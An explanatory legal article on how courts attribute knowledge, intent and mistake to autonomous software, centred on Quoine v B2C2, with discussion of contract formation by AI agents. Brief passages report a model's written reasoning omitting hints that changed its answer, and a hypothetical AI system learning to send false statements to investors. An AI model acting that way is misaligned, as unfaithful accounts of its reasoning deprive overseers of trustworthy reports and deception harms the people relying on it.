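# How courts attribute knowledge, intent and mistake to autonomous software

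## Why does the law ask what a machine's owner knew or intended?

In law, *attribution* means treating an act, a statement or a state of mind as belonging to a particular person or company. Under these rules, a shop is bound by the sales its cashier makes, and a company is responsible for a false statement its directors approve. Courts have long applied such rules to machines that deal with the public, beginning with ticket dispensers and cash machines. More recent cases concern trading programs, chatbots and AI systems that browse, buy and write to people on someone's behalf.

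Whether a contract stands or a false statement is a crime often depends on what a person knew, intended or mistakenly believed, and a program does not count as a person. A court faced with a harmful or surprising output therefore looks for a person behind it. That may be the *developer* that built the system, the *deployer* that used it in its dealings with others, or the *user* who gave it instructions.

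### Four rules for one wrong price

Suppose the pricing program of an online shop shows a £2,000 camera at £20, and a customer orders one.

A shop that lists the wrong price by mistake will want to cancel the sale. Contract law can allow this under the doctrine of *unilateral mistake*, which applies when one party was mistaken and the other knew it, or in some cases should have known it. A customer may keep the bargain if they thought the price was a clearance offer, but not if they saw that it was a mistake. The outcome also depended on knowledge in *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 Singapore case in which programs had made the trades on both sides.

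If the shop's managers had chosen the price as bait and never meant to deliver a camera, their intent would make taking the money fraud, even though the screen and the order would look the same. Intent often separates lawful trading from market manipulation too. Traders often cancel orders lawfully, but a trader who places orders already meaning to cancel them, to give others a false picture of demand, commits what US law calls *spoofing*. In *United States v Coscia* (2017), a US appeals court upheld the spoofing conviction of a man whose programs had placed the orders.

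Negligence concerns conduct, so if a contractor installed the pricing program without testing it, the shop may recover its loss from the contractor even if the contractor sincerely believed the program worked. The test is whether the contractor took reasonable care. A Canadian tribunal applied the same test to an airline in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), after its chatbot gave a customer a wrong answer. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, describes a harder case. A household robot, thoroughly tested and never known to hurt anyone, injures an infant while cleaning, for reasons nobody can find. Its makers would struggle to argue that the injury was unforeseeable, since even a very small risk is enough and nobody need have foreseen exactly how it would happen. But if they took every reasonable precaution, they did not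 breach their duty of care, and a negligence claim fails.

A trader can also commit an offence by showing the wrong price without knowing or intending it. Britain's Trade Descriptions Act 1968 made it an offence to indicate a price lower than the real one. In *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971), a supermarket's posters offered washing powder at a shilling off, but the shelves held only full-price packets, and a pensioner who had to pay the full price complained. Lord Reid, one of the judges, explained that such offences arose because consumer statutes were very often impossible to enforce if prosecutors had to prove a guilty mind. Without that requirement, courts convicted people who had done nothing wrong, so Parliament added defences. The defence in this Act was for a trader who had taken all reasonable precautions and could show that the fault lay with someone else.

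Rules that require intent, knowledge or carelessness impose *fault-based liability*, and rules that require none of them impose *strict liability*. Strict liability is much easier for a court to apply when a program has caused the damage, because the court does not have to establish anyone's state of mind. Most disputes over autonomous software arise under fault-based rules.

### Knowledge, and how courts prove it

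*Actual knowledge* is what a person knew. It includes what the person deliberately avoided finding out. In *Westminster City Council v Croyalgrange Ltd* (House of Lords, 1986), a prosecution over an unlicensed sex establishment, Lord Bridge said that a court may find knowledge where a defendant shut his eyes to the obvious, or asked no questions because he suspected the answer. *Constructive knowledge* is what the law treats a person as knowing because a reasonable person in that position would have known it.

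A customer who read on a forum that the £20 price was a mistake had actual knowledge. A customer who bought without thinking, when any ordinary buyer would have stopped, had only constructive knowledge. Some rules require actual knowledge and others accept constructive knowledge, and the difference matters more when a program does the buying. Someone who leaves a program to trade overnight knows nothing about the individual deals. They therefore lack the knowledge that a rule based on actual knowledge requires, unless the court considers what someone else knew or what was known earlier. If constructive knowledge is enough, the court can ask what a reasonable trader would have realised on seeing the prices.

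Courts infer states of mind even when no machine is involved. Defendants seldom admit to knowing, so a judge or jury infers it from what they wrote, what they stood to gain, how odd the price was and what they did next. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, list the outward signs of intent that lawyers and philosophers have long relied on, including purpose, foresight and persistence over time. They propose scoring AI systems on the same signs but have not yet tried the scale on real ones. A program leaves plenty of outward evidence in its logs and code. Unlike in a human case, though, the conduct is the program's and the mind, if there is one to find, is someone else's, so a court needs a further rule to connect them.

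### Why the program cannot answer for itself

A *legal person* is anything that can hold rights and duties, which includes owning property, making contracts, suing and being sued. Every human being is one, and so is a company. Indian law gives a form of this status to temples, and New Zealand law gives one to a river, so a legislature could in principle extend it to software. None of the courts in the cases below has treated software as a person. AI systems are property in the United States (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026, *Operational Agency*), and Idaho and Utah have passed statutes that expressly deny them personhood. A program therefore cannot own property or have legal duties, and nobody can sue or prosecute it. Patent law has a similar limit. In *Thaler v Vidal* (2022), an American appeals court held that only a natural person can be an inventor, which ruled out the machine DABUS.

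So what a system "knew" has no legal weight in itself. The Law Commission gives the example of a company that lets an AI system handle all its messages to investors. The system learns that false statements sell better, and it sends them without any employee reading them first. Under English law, it is a crime to induce someone to invest by making a statement one knows to be false, or by making a false statement recklessly, which means unreasonably taking a risk one is aware of. The system cannot commit that crime, and nobody at the company knew of any particular falsehood. The staff may not have been reckless either, if they had tested the system properly and thought such behaviour very unlikely. It is therefore possible that no one is guilty, even though investors lost money on false statements.

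Some scholars would close such gaps by giving advanced AI systems a limited legal personality. The Law Commission warns that developers could use their systems to shield themselves from liability, and that it would be awkward to give a program funds to pay damages, but it makes no recommendation.

### How the law already moves acts and minds between persons

Since the program cannot be the defendant, courts turn to rules that lawyers developed for human beings and companies.

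In the law of *agency*, an *agent in law* is a person with authority to act for another, the *principal*, and the agent's acts have legal effect for the principal. When a gallery's buyer signs for a painting, the gallery owns the painting and owes the price. What the buyer learned about the painting while doing the job generally counts as the gallery's knowledge too. Authority may be real, or it may be *apparent*, meaning that the principal has let others believe the agent has it. Although computing happens to use the same word, an AI agent is not an agent in law, because an agent in law has to be a person.

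Under *vicarious liability*, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, however careful the employer was. American courts have convicted companies of crimes on this basis since a 1909 Supreme Court decision. The employer's state of mind is irrelevant, but the employee's may matter, because the employee must first have committed a wrong. A van driver who drives carelessly commits one, but a program owes no duty of care, so it is ordinarily understood to commit no wrong for which its owner could be vicariously liable.

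*Corporate attribution* concerns rules that require the company itself to have known or intended something. In *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass*, the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, held that a store manager who had failed to check the shelves was not the company, so Tesco could blame him and escape conviction. Only those who direct a company, normally its board, managing director and perhaps other senior officers, act *as* the company. Lord Reid said of such a person that "his mind is the mind of the company". In *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995), an appeal from New Zealand to the Privy Council in London, a chief investment officer had bought a large shareholding without the knowledge of the board or the managing director. The Privy Council held that the company knew what he knew. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that no single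 test fits every rule, so a court must interpret the particular rule to work out whose knowledge its makers meant to count.

Most judges and commentators have adopted the approach in *Meridian*, according to Lim (2021), a company lawyer at the National University of Singapore, who adds that it leaves companies unsure of their legal position. The UK Supreme Court took the same approach in *Singularis v Daiwa* (2019). The law firm DAC Beachcroft reports that Lady Hale held in that case that attribution always depends on its context and purpose.

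In criminal law, Parliament has now gone well beyond *Tesco*. Within weeks of that decision, an MP complained that a large company could escape liability by blaming one of its managers, but the minister declined to act (Hansard, 1971). Since 29 June 2026, under section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act, a company commits any offence that a senior manager commits within the actual or apparent scope of their authority (CMS, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, 2026). *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (Osborne Clarke, 2026) notes that section 250 has no defence for companies with good compliance procedures, which had helped Tesco win its case. The section still requires a human manager to commit an offence. All these doctrines attribute one person's acts or state of mind to another, so they cannot satisfy a rule that requires knowledge or intent when no human being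 had either.

### Whose mind stands behind the output?

How hard it is for a court to identify whose knowledge or intent matters depends on the kind of software. A *deterministic program* always gives the same output for the same input, following rules its programmer wrote. The output may still surprise the program's owner, but a court can ask what the programmer had in mind. With simple machines, courts did not need to ask even that. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), Lord Denning in the English Court of Appeal treated a car park's owner as making an offer to drivers by holding the ticket machine out as ready for use. In *Kennison v Daire* (1986), where a man withdrew money from a cash machine after closing his account, the High Court of Australia considered the bank's consent and found that it had never agreed to pay him.

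A *learned system*, such as the language model behind a chatbot, gets its behaviour from training on data, so no programmer wrote the rule behind a given output. There is little point in asking the developer's engineers what they meant by a particular sentence, because none of them meant it. A human decision-maker can give evidence about their reasons, but the Law Commission warns that a model's account of how it reached an answer is not necessarily reliable. People did decide how to train and test the system, what to warn customers about and how closely to watch it. Those decisions are good evidence of whether they took care, but much weaker evidence of whether anyone knew of, or intended, a particular output.

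An *AI agent* is a learned system that carries out a task in several steps, such as browsing, buying or writing to others, without a person approving each step. Mukherjee and Chang imagine a user who asks for a report on market trends. The system launches more agents to gather material, and these reproduce copyrighted works on a large scale. The user asked for nothing unlawful, and the developer can point to the product's many lawful uses. *Amazon v Perplexity*, filed in California in 2025, concerns a real agent that shops inside customers' Amazon accounts. The parties dispute whether the customer's permission is enough to give it access.

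Chiappetta and Mahari call the result an attribution failure, in which the developer may lack the required state of mind, the user may be too far from the decision, and the system cannot bear a duty. The Law Commission is more cautious. It accepts that such gaps are most likely with highly autonomous systems, but points out that the law already leaves nobody liable for some harms, so a gap calls for reform only where it defeats the purpose of the rule. Meanwhile, the disputes that courts have had to decide have raised seven questions.

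| Question | Leading case | What the machine or program did |
|---|---|---|
| Who contracted? | *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (England, 1971) | Issued a parking ticket to a driver |
| Who was mistaken? | *Quoine v B2C2* (Singapore, 2020) | Traded at prices far from the market's |
| Who was deceived? | *Kennison v Daire* (Australia, 1986) | Paid out cash on a closed account |
| Who spoke? | *Moffatt v Air Canada* (Canada, 2024) | Gave a customer wrong information about a fare |
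| Who invented? | *Thaler v Vidal* (United States, 2022) | Produced designs for which its owner sought patents |
| Who intended? | *United States v Coscia* (United States, 2017) | Placed large orders and quickly cancelled them |
| Who acted? | *Amazon v Perplexity* (United States, begun 2025) | Shopped in customers' accounts |

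## How can people be bound by a contract that only software made?

A contract needs an offer and an acceptance, but an ordinary online sale involves only one human. If someone orders a kettle at three in the morning, the shop's software takes the order and nobody at the shop learns of it until later. The sale is still valid, because courts in English-speaking countries judge agreement *objectively*. They ask what each side's words and conduct would convey to a reasonable person, and give much less weight to private thoughts. In *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents*, the American law professor Hoffman cites *Lucy v Zehmer*, in which the court held a man to a deal he swore he had made as a joke.

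A shop can therefore owe a customer a kettle without knowing about the sale, but only if it did something beforehand that counts as agreeing.

### From the ticket machine to the trading program

In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking*, the owner made an offer by holding the ticket machine out as ready for use, and the driver accepted it by putting money in. Everything the owner does to make such a contract happens before the customer arrives. Thornton was injured in the car park, and the ticket referred to conditions that excluded liability for injury. Lord Denning concluded that these conditions came too late, because the contract was already complete when the ticket came out. A driver can argue with a human attendant before paying, but not with a machine.

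*Software Solutions Partners* (English High Court, 2007) arose from a tax dispute involving insurance software. Customs officials had ruled that the software could assess and accept risks on behalf of insurers, but in 2004 they decided that the supplier's services were not exempt from value added tax, according to *R (on the application of Software Solutions Partners Ltd) v CRC* (2007), a note in the British tax magazine Taxation. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) describes how the software worked. An insurance broker typed in what a customer needed. The software calculated quotes using criteria that the insurers had agreed in advance, and it determined whether each risk was acceptable without referring it back to them. If the customer accepted a quote, the software generated the policy.

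So an insurer could, for a time, cover a driver or a house it did not know about. The High Court held that the insurers had invited brokers, expressly or by implication, to use the software to make contracts, and had undertaken to honour the policies it generated. The judge compared this with *Thornton*. The insurers were bound even though they had settled only the method for calculating a price and choosing customers, whereas a car park charges every driver the posted price.

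In the insurance case, a human being was still on the other side, since the broker and the customer both knew what they were buying. In *Quoine*, programs acted for both sides, and neither side knew that the trades would happen or at what price. The Singapore judges held that lack of knowledge had not prevented a contract in the insurance case and did not prevent one here. The contract formed when one program's offer met the other's acceptance. Chief Justice Menon added that the parties were content to abide by what the programs did, at least while it stayed "within the ambit of their programmed parameters". The court did not have to decide what happens when a program goes beyond them.

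### When the computer makes an error

An American court had dealt much earlier with a computer that did something its owner did not want. In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v Bockhorst* (US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit, 1972), a driver let his car insurance lapse, had an accident, and then paid the premium. State Farm's computer reinstated the policy with effect from before the accident. The company argued that this was an error and that it should not have to pay. The court held State Farm to the backdated reinstatement. The judges reasoned that a computer works only on the information and directions that people supply, so State Farm's own employees were responsible for the error.

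Under this principle, a business answers for its computer's dealings with customers as it would for its staff's. This goes further than the insurance software case, where the policies met criteria the insurers had chosen. State Farm had never agreed to cover accidents that had already happened, so advance consent cannot explain the result. The court relied instead on the company's responsibility for its employees' mistakes.

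That reasoning does not help a customer who knows that the computer has made a mistake and tries to profit from it, because the law of unilateral mistake may then undo the contract. It also works only if someone can trace the output to a human instruction. This is possible with a deterministic program, but a learned system may produce an offer that no instruction explains. A court could still hold the company to such an offer, but it would need another basis, such as the company's decision to let the system deal with customers.

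### What the American statute provides

Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every American state has enacted, lets the *electronic agents* of two parties form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or reviewed the resulting terms. An electronic agent is a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records without review by an individual. The official comment treats the agent, despite its name, as a tool of the person who uses it. Section 14 also covers a person who deals with a program, such as a shopper who clicks a button knowing that the click will complete an order. Ordinary law determines the terms of the contract.

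The drafters had programs with preset instructions in mind, but in their comment they foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously and left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly.

Section 10 lets a person undo certain errors. Suppose a shopper wants one lamp but types 11 by accident, and the website gives her no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. She can cancel the order if she promptly tells the seller when she discovers the error, takes reasonable steps to return the lamps, and has not used or benefited from them. The seller cannot remove this right by contract, but she would normally lose it if the website had a page asking her to check the quantity.

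The right belongs to an individual who makes an error in dealing with someone else's program. It does not help a shop whose own program misprices a camera. Its wording also does not seem to cover a shopper whose AI agent orders eleven lamps, because the agent made the error, not the shopper. Both the shop and the shopper would have to rely on the parties' contract or on other law, including the law of mistake.

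### The United Nations model law

The Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024) covers both deterministic and non-deterministic systems and deals directly with unexpected behavior. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission that drafts model trade laws for states to enact, published its text and an official guide. Under article 5, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no human reviewed or intervened in its formation. The drafters used the word "action" instead of "decision" to avoid implying that a system has a will of its own.

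Under Article 7, if the parties have agreed a procedure for attributing a system's actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise the action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry out such actions, and an unexpected outcome is not by itself a reason to deny attribution. According to the guide, a court should look for the person with the strongest link to the action, considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. That person need not have known about the particular action. When a trader uses software that a platform runs for many customers, the action will therefore often be the trader's, although the trader may have a separate claim against the platform.

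Attribution under article 7 does not settle who pays. Article 8, which states may leave out, lets a party escape an unexpected action if two conditions are met:

- the party could not reasonably have expected the action; and
- the other side knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the party did not expect it.

If a shop's pricing system offers a £2,000 camera for £20, article 7 attributes the offer to the shop. But a customer cannot hold the shop to the sale if the shop could not reasonably have expected that price and the customer knew or ought to have known this. A customer with good reason to think it was a clearance offer can hold the shop to it. The parties can agree on a different rule, so a trading platform can keep its own procedure for reversing erroneous trades.

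Article 8 applies whether the cause was a programming error, outside interference or a learned system that was working as designed, so no judge has to find out what a programmer was thinking. But the article still depends on what the other party knew, and if that party also used a program, a court must again decide whose knowledge counts. The drafters considered a general rule for determining a party's state of mind from the design of its system and the circumstances of its use, but they left the question to judges.

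The model law has no force until a state enacts it, and there is little sign that any has. UNCITRAL's (2026) status table, updated on 1 September, lists enactments of its other model laws but has no column for this one. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* reports that UNCITRAL's 1996 model law on electronic commerce has spread to more than 100 jurisdictions. It also reports that a new Commonwealth model law aims to help member states adopt the later texts. Businesses can also settle attribution by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers draft terms for this purpose, though the European Law Institute had not approved them when the draft appeared in May.

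### Does an AI agent's click accept the terms?

Someone who switches on a trading program has usually chosen what it trades and how it sets prices, but someone who tells an AI agent to replace a broken vacuum cleaner has left much more open. Patel (2026), in *Contracting By Agent*, argues that courts should ask whether the user's earlier instruction, together with what the agent later did, amounts to assent to the terms of the purchase, and that they need not ask whether an AI system can make a contract, since the law already gives legal effect to automated processes. The more precisely the user described the purchase, the easier it is to treat the agent's act as carrying out the instruction. Patel's hard cases are ordinary purchases, such as an agent booking a non-refundable fare or buying an equivalent household product whose terms create a recurring subscription.

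According to Cripps' *Artificial acceptance*, a guide from an English law firm, an AI system is an instrument through which the user acts, and the user is bound by the terms the system accepts. But the rules for online terms assume a human reader. Under American law, a website's terms generally bind a visitor who had reasonably clear notice of them and then did something that showed agreement. Proskauer's *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026) covers several recent rulings. One federal appeals court refused to enforce an arbitration agreement because the link to the terms was not conspicuous enough, and another enforced an arbitration clause on a different website. In *Hoover v Cleo AI*, a trial court reached both results because the claimants had seen different screens.

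Judges can examine sign-up pages closely. In a case against xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, the judge found the sign-up notice too small, too faint and too far from the buttons, according to PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint*. The judge also thought a multicoloured Google logo on the page probably drew the eye away from the notice.

Rules about how visibly a website must display its terms make little sense for an AI agent that reads the page's text directly, since pale type is no harder for it to process than black. If the agent's access to the text counts as notice to the user, even a clause that a person would struggle to find could apply. If notice depends only on what the user saw, a shop could display its terms clearly and still fail to bind a customer whose agent had clicked "I agree".

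One answer comes from an older American case, *Register.com v Verio* (2004). A company used software to collect data every day from a website that attached conditions to its use. The conditions appeared only after each batch of data had arrived, so the company said it had never accepted them. The appeals court held that the company was bound because it had seen the conditions many times and the people behind the software knew what they were. That reasoning applies to a business that returns to the same site every day, but not to a shopper whose agent visits an unfamiliar shop once.

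No court appears to have decided in 2025 or 2026 whether an AI agent's click binds its user to a website's terms. The August 2026 appeal ruling in *Amazon v Perplexity* was about access to Amazon's systems. Patel expects that if the question reaches a court, users will have a stronger argument that the terms are unfair. Judges have often upheld standard online terms because the customer had a chance to read them, and that reasoning is weaker when the customer never visited the page. He still doubts that courts would strike down standard terms wholesale.

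### When the software exceeds its instructions

Suppose the user sets a £30 limit for a water filter and the software pays £45. If a human assistant had done this, the shop could hold the employer to the price only if the assistant had apparent authority. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, rejects this analysis for software. It says a program cannot legally be an agent, so a person whose program malfunctions, even in a way nobody anticipated, is in the same position as someone whose other tools fail. On that view, the user owes £45.

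The model law would usually lead to the same result, because a shop that sees only an ordinary order has no reason to suspect that it breaks a limit. If the shop did know of the limit, the user could avoid the order under article 8. Shops may come to know of such limits more often. Hoffman reports that the companies building payment systems for AI agents have spent the past year securing signed records of what each agent was told and authorised to do. A seller that receives the user's spending limit with the order would find it hard to claim it didn't know.

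These records can show whether an agent stayed within its instructions, but they can't reliably show why it agreed to a particular term, which may matter when the contract is ambiguous and a court wants to know what the parties understood by it. Hoffman cites 2025 research by the AI company Anthropic in which hints planted in a question changed a model's answer, but the model's written reasoning mentioned them only about a quarter of the time. If asked later why it agreed to a term, a model generates a new explanation, which may differ from the one it gives the next day. Hoffman drafts a contract clause that would stop parties from using such explanations to interpret a deal but still allow agents' records as evidence in disputes over authority.

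The European Commission wants consumers to set the limits of their software agents' authority. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), article 26 of the regulation the Commission proposed on 11 November would apply to businesses that offer consumers software capable of making contracts for them. On first use, the consumer would choose whether to confirm every purchase, only some (such as those above a certain price), or none. Whatever the consumer chose, if the agent's provider earns a commission on a purchase, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation. The rules would not cover financial services. If the European Parliament and the Council agree on a text, the rules would apply twelve months after the regulation enters into force.

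## Whose knowledge counted when two trading programs dealt with each other?

A party that wants to escape a binding contract made entirely by software at a wildly wrong price will usually plead unilateral mistake, which depends on what the other side knew. In *Quoine v B2C2*, two programs traded at about 250 times the market price, and no human on either side knew of the contracts until hours later. The judges therefore had to decide whose knowledge to examine, and at what moment. Four of the five appeal judges looked chiefly at what the man who wrote the seller's program had in mind when he wrote it. The fifth asked what any trader would have thought on seeing the trades.

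### A missed update

Quoine, a Singapore company, ran an exchange on which customers swapped one cryptocurrency for another. It also traded there as a *market maker*, a trader who constantly offers both to buy and to sell and earns the small gap between the two prices. Software called the Quoter Program placed Quoine's orders, basing their prices on those at other exchanges. Quoine's chief technology officer, Mario Gomez Lozada, estimated that the company supplied about 98% of the market making on the exchange.

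On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed the passwords on several of its systems for security reasons, and through an oversight its staff did not update the Quoter Program to match. The program could no longer read outside prices, so it stopped placing new orders to trade ether (ETH) for bitcoin (BTC). An alert should have reported the failure, but it was switched off. Trading in this pair was light, so the old orders took six days to run out.

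By late evening on 19 April, the *order book*, the list of offers waiting to be accepted, was nearly empty. Two customers, the firm Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, were trading with ether borrowed from Quoine. The exchange's software continually recalculated what it would cost each of them to buy the ether back at the prices in the order book. With few sellers left, that cost rose until the software treated their collateral as too small. It then forcibly closed their positions, as the loan terms allowed, by buying ether on their behalf at the best price on offer without contacting them first.

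Pulsar's forced purchases began at 11.31 pm. The early ones cost between 0.03949 and 0.04233 BTC per ETH, the ordinary price, according to the Singapore International Commercial Court's trial judgment, *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019). When those offers ran out, the software took other traders' offers at prices from 0.05 up to 1 BTC. At 11.52 pm B2C2, an English market maker, made new offers at 9.99999 and 10 BTC, and the software accepted them because nobody was selling for less. Mr Tomita's forced purchases began at 11.53 pm.

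B2C2 sold 309.2518 ETH and received 3,092.517116 BTC. At the market rate of about 0.04 BTC per ETH, it would have received roughly 12.4 BTC. B2C2's software valued a bitcoin at $1,200 and an ether at $50 for its internal checks, so by those figures the company had swapped about $15,000 of ether for some $3.7 million of bitcoin. Pulsar could not have paid, since its account held about 13.5 BTC. The exchange debited more than 3,000 BTC because its software did not check a borrower's balance before buying, which Lozada admitted in court was a design flaw. The Singapore Court of Appeal counted 13 trades where the trial judge had counted seven, but the difference did not affect the outcome.

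At 6.15 the next morning B2C2's co-founder, Maxime Boonen, emailed Quoine to ask for an urgent call, with a subject line that began "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day, with strong encouragement from Pulsar, and took the bitcoin back from B2C2's account. B2C2 then sued Quoine.

### Where the price of ten bitcoin came from

Boonen, who had worked at Google and Goldman Sachs, had written nearly all of B2C2's trading software. It ran day and night on 15 exchanges, but the two founders watched it only during business hours. The program was deterministic. To set a price, it read the 20 best orders on an exchange, ignored the very small ones, calculated a figure from the rest and then adjusted that figure in several steps. With an empty order book, it would have had no prices to calculate from and would have stopped with an error, so Boonen supplied made-up ones,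 which he called *deep prices*.

His first deep price for selling ether was close to infinity. He later lowered it to about 50 BTC, and in June 2016, ten months before the trades, to 10 BTC. Quoine argued that he had done this to profit from other people's failures. Its expert, Vikram Kapoor, pointed out that an exchange was less likely to reject an offer at 10 BTC than one at 50. He noted that the program limited how much ether it would sell in one order but not how much bitcoin it could receive in return. He also suspected that someone at B2C2 had changed the code on 13 April, the day of the password change, to make it quote more often.

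The trial judge, Simon Thorley, rejected the suspicion about 13 April because the data showed that the program had kept quoting at the same speed. He also accepted Boonen's account of the price. B2C2 had been using one deep price for every currency pair, and when it began trading more volatile pairs, such as bitcoin against the South African rand, Boonen gave each pair its own. Boonen admitted choosing 10 BTC partly so that exchanges would not reject it. He also wanted a price so favourable that B2C2 "would not regret it" if someone accepted. Thorley concluded that the design was not wholly defensive, since Boonen had hoped to profit if such an unlikely trade took place. He called it opportunistic but "in no respect sinister".

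### Why Quoine had to rely on its customers' mistake

Under Quoine's terms, a filled order was "irreversible". Other exchanges had clauses allowing them to cancel abnormal trades, but Quoine did not. A month before the trades, it had warned in a risk statement on its website that it might cancel a transaction based on an "aberrant value". Both courts held that this had not changed the contract, because customers had no notice that the statement contained a new term. The appeal majority added that the clause would not have helped Quoine anyway, because it covered values the system produced that the customer had never intended, and here each program had quoted what its owner had set it to quote. The courts also refused to read an unwritten power to cancel into terms that made filled orders irreversible.

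That left the argument that the sales were invalid. The sales were between B2C2 and the two borrowers, not Quoine, but the appeal judges assumed, without deciding, that Quoine could still rely on its customers' mistake as a defence to its own breach of contract.

Singapore law has two versions of unilateral mistake:

- At *common law*, the other party must have had actual knowledge of the mistake. The contract is then *void*, meaning that it never existed.
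- In *equity*, a body of rules that English judges developed to soften the common law, constructive knowledge is enough, but the other party must also have behaved unconscionably. The contract is then *voidable*. It stands until a court sets it aside, and the court can refuse to do so, for instance to protect an innocent person who has since bought the goods.

The leading case is *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com* (2005), in which the Singapore Court of Appeal dealt with a website that sold printers at a mistaken price. One buyer realised the offer was too good to be true and told his friends, who bought printers too. The court found that each of the buyers before it had actually known of the error, so their contracts were void. Although a computer took the orders, a person had made the mistake and other people had noticed it, as might have happened in a shop.

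The discussion of equity in *Digilandmall* was not needed for the result, and the judges in *Quoine* acknowledged a difficulty in it without resolving it. Constructive knowledge covers people who were unaware of a mistake but should have known of it, and a person can hardly act unconscionably about a mistake they don't know about.

At common law, at least, the mistake must be about a term of the contract. In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a racehorse trainer who wanted old oats bought new ones after his manager had seen a sample. The judges held that he could not escape the contract merely because the farmer knew he believed the oats were old. The farmer had to know that the trainer thought the farmer was *promising* old oats. A seller who has promised nothing about the age of the goods need not correct a buyer's mistake about it.

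The rule can be harsh. In *Statoil v Louis Dreyfus* (2008), an English case, a company settled a claim for the late return of a ship after its employee got the date of unloading wrong by 11 days. The other side's employee noticed the error before the settlement and said nothing. The court still held the company to the settlement because the date was not one of its terms.

### The finding that came first

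Quoine therefore had to show that the borrowers had been mistaken about a term. Pulsar's co-founder testified, and B2C2 did not dispute, that his firm had never contemplated trades so far from the market price. Thorley treated this as a mistake about price, and therefore fundamental to the contracts. He rejected Quoine's defence only because Boonen had not known of the mistake.

Chief Justice Menon, writing for the four judges in the majority, disagreed with him on this point. Both programs had worked as they were supposed to, and the borrowers' software had followed their orders to buy at the best price available. The borrowers had made a wrong assumption about the background, that Quoine's exchange would not fail or that safeguards would stop the trading if it did. That put them in the same position as the company in *Statoil*. The majority compared Quoine's faulty system to a lie told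 by a third person. If someone accepts an offer because of such a lie, the contract stands, provided the person who made the offer neither knew of the lie nor had any part in it.

*Making Mistakes with Machines* (Dhanoa, 2021) uses a joke to show how instructions can differ from intentions. A programmer whose spouse asks for a loaf of bread and adds "If they have eggs, pick up a dozen" comes home with thirteen loaves. The programmer has followed the words exactly, but nobody wanted the result. On the majority's reasoning, a trader who gives a program instructions is in the spouse's position. The order means what the program does with it, and wrongly predicting events is not a mistake about the order's terms.

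This finding was enough to defeat the common law argument, as the majority half acknowledged when they said that it "might be sufficient". They went on to consider B2C2's knowledge because of the argument in equity. Singapore courts had not settled whether equity can relieve a person who was mistaken about the circumstances rather than about a term. The majority left that question open, assumed in Quoine's favour that there had been a mistake of the right kind, and asked whether B2C2 had known of it. The best-known part of the judgment, on the programmer's knowledge, is therefore the main reason for rejecting the argument in equity but only a second reason for rejecting the common law argument. A later court that disliked the programmer test could fairly say that the common law result did not depend on it.

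### Whose knowledge, when, and of what

Thorley began by contrasting a trading program with a kitchen blender. If a court needs to know why a blender ran, it asks the cook who put in the ingredients and pressed the button. But the programmer, not the person who starts the program, decides what a trading program will do. Thorley therefore held that where a deterministic program has acted, the court should consider the state of mind the programmer had when writing the relevant part. He expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that might be said to have a mind of its own.

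The majority agreed, and they also limited their ruling to deterministic programs. The parties had known nothing of the individual trades, so it was pointless to ask what they knew about them. A deterministic program does only what its programmer set it to do, so a court can trace its output back to the programmer. But the majority added detail to the test in two ways.

Thorley's rule covered only the time of programming. The majority extended the relevant period until the contract forms and held that the knowledge of the person running the program counts as well. Otherwise, someone could write a program innocently, learn later that a counterparty was making a mistake, and leave the program running to profit from it.

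The majority also defined what the programmer has to know. Nobody can know the details of a mistake before it happens, so the majority asked about a kind of mistake. When writing the program, the programmer must have had actual or constructive knowledge that the offer would "only ever" be accepted by mistake, and must have meant to profit from such a mistake.

This test is hard to meet because a mistake must be the only explanation. A programmer who can point to one honest reason why somebody might accept the price has a defence, even if a mistake was by far the most likely reason. The majority's test also requires exploitation of the mistake as well as knowledge of it. Lord Mance pointed out in his dissent that the common law rule on mistake has always covered a party who knows of the other's mistake and says nothing, whether or not they did anything to bring the bargain about.

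On the majority's test, Boonen clearly did not know of the mistake. He knew that an order book might empty and that his deep price would then go out to the exchange, but he thought it unlikely that anyone would accept it and had not considered in detail how that might happen. He may have realised that somebody's error could be one cause, but he did not think it the only possible cause, since these markets were new, unregulated and volatile. He had never thought about borrowers and forced purchases. The majority said that he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events" to know of this mistake.

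Quoine's argument on constructive knowledge failed for much the same reason. Thorley held that Quoine had to prove Boonen irrational, judged against a person in exactly Boonen's position, with Boonen's own reasons for choosing the price. This favours the programmer more than the usual test of what a reasonable person would have realised, and it left little room to find constructive knowledge once Quoine had failed to prove actual knowledge.

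Quoine relied heavily on the email. It argued that if Boonen saw at once that the exchange had broken down, he must have known that trades at 10 BTC meant a mistake. The majority replied that the email showed what he knew after the contracts had formed, which was too late to count. They also thought the email helped B2C2, because Boonen's surprise suggested that he had not planned to exploit such a mistake.

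B2C2 therefore won on breach of contract. It was entitled to damages, to be assessed at a later hearing, instead of the bitcoin. Thorley had refused to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin because the price had risen so much since 2017 that doing so would have caused Quoine substantial hardship. The appeal judges reversed his separate finding that Quoine had held its customers' bitcoin on trust.

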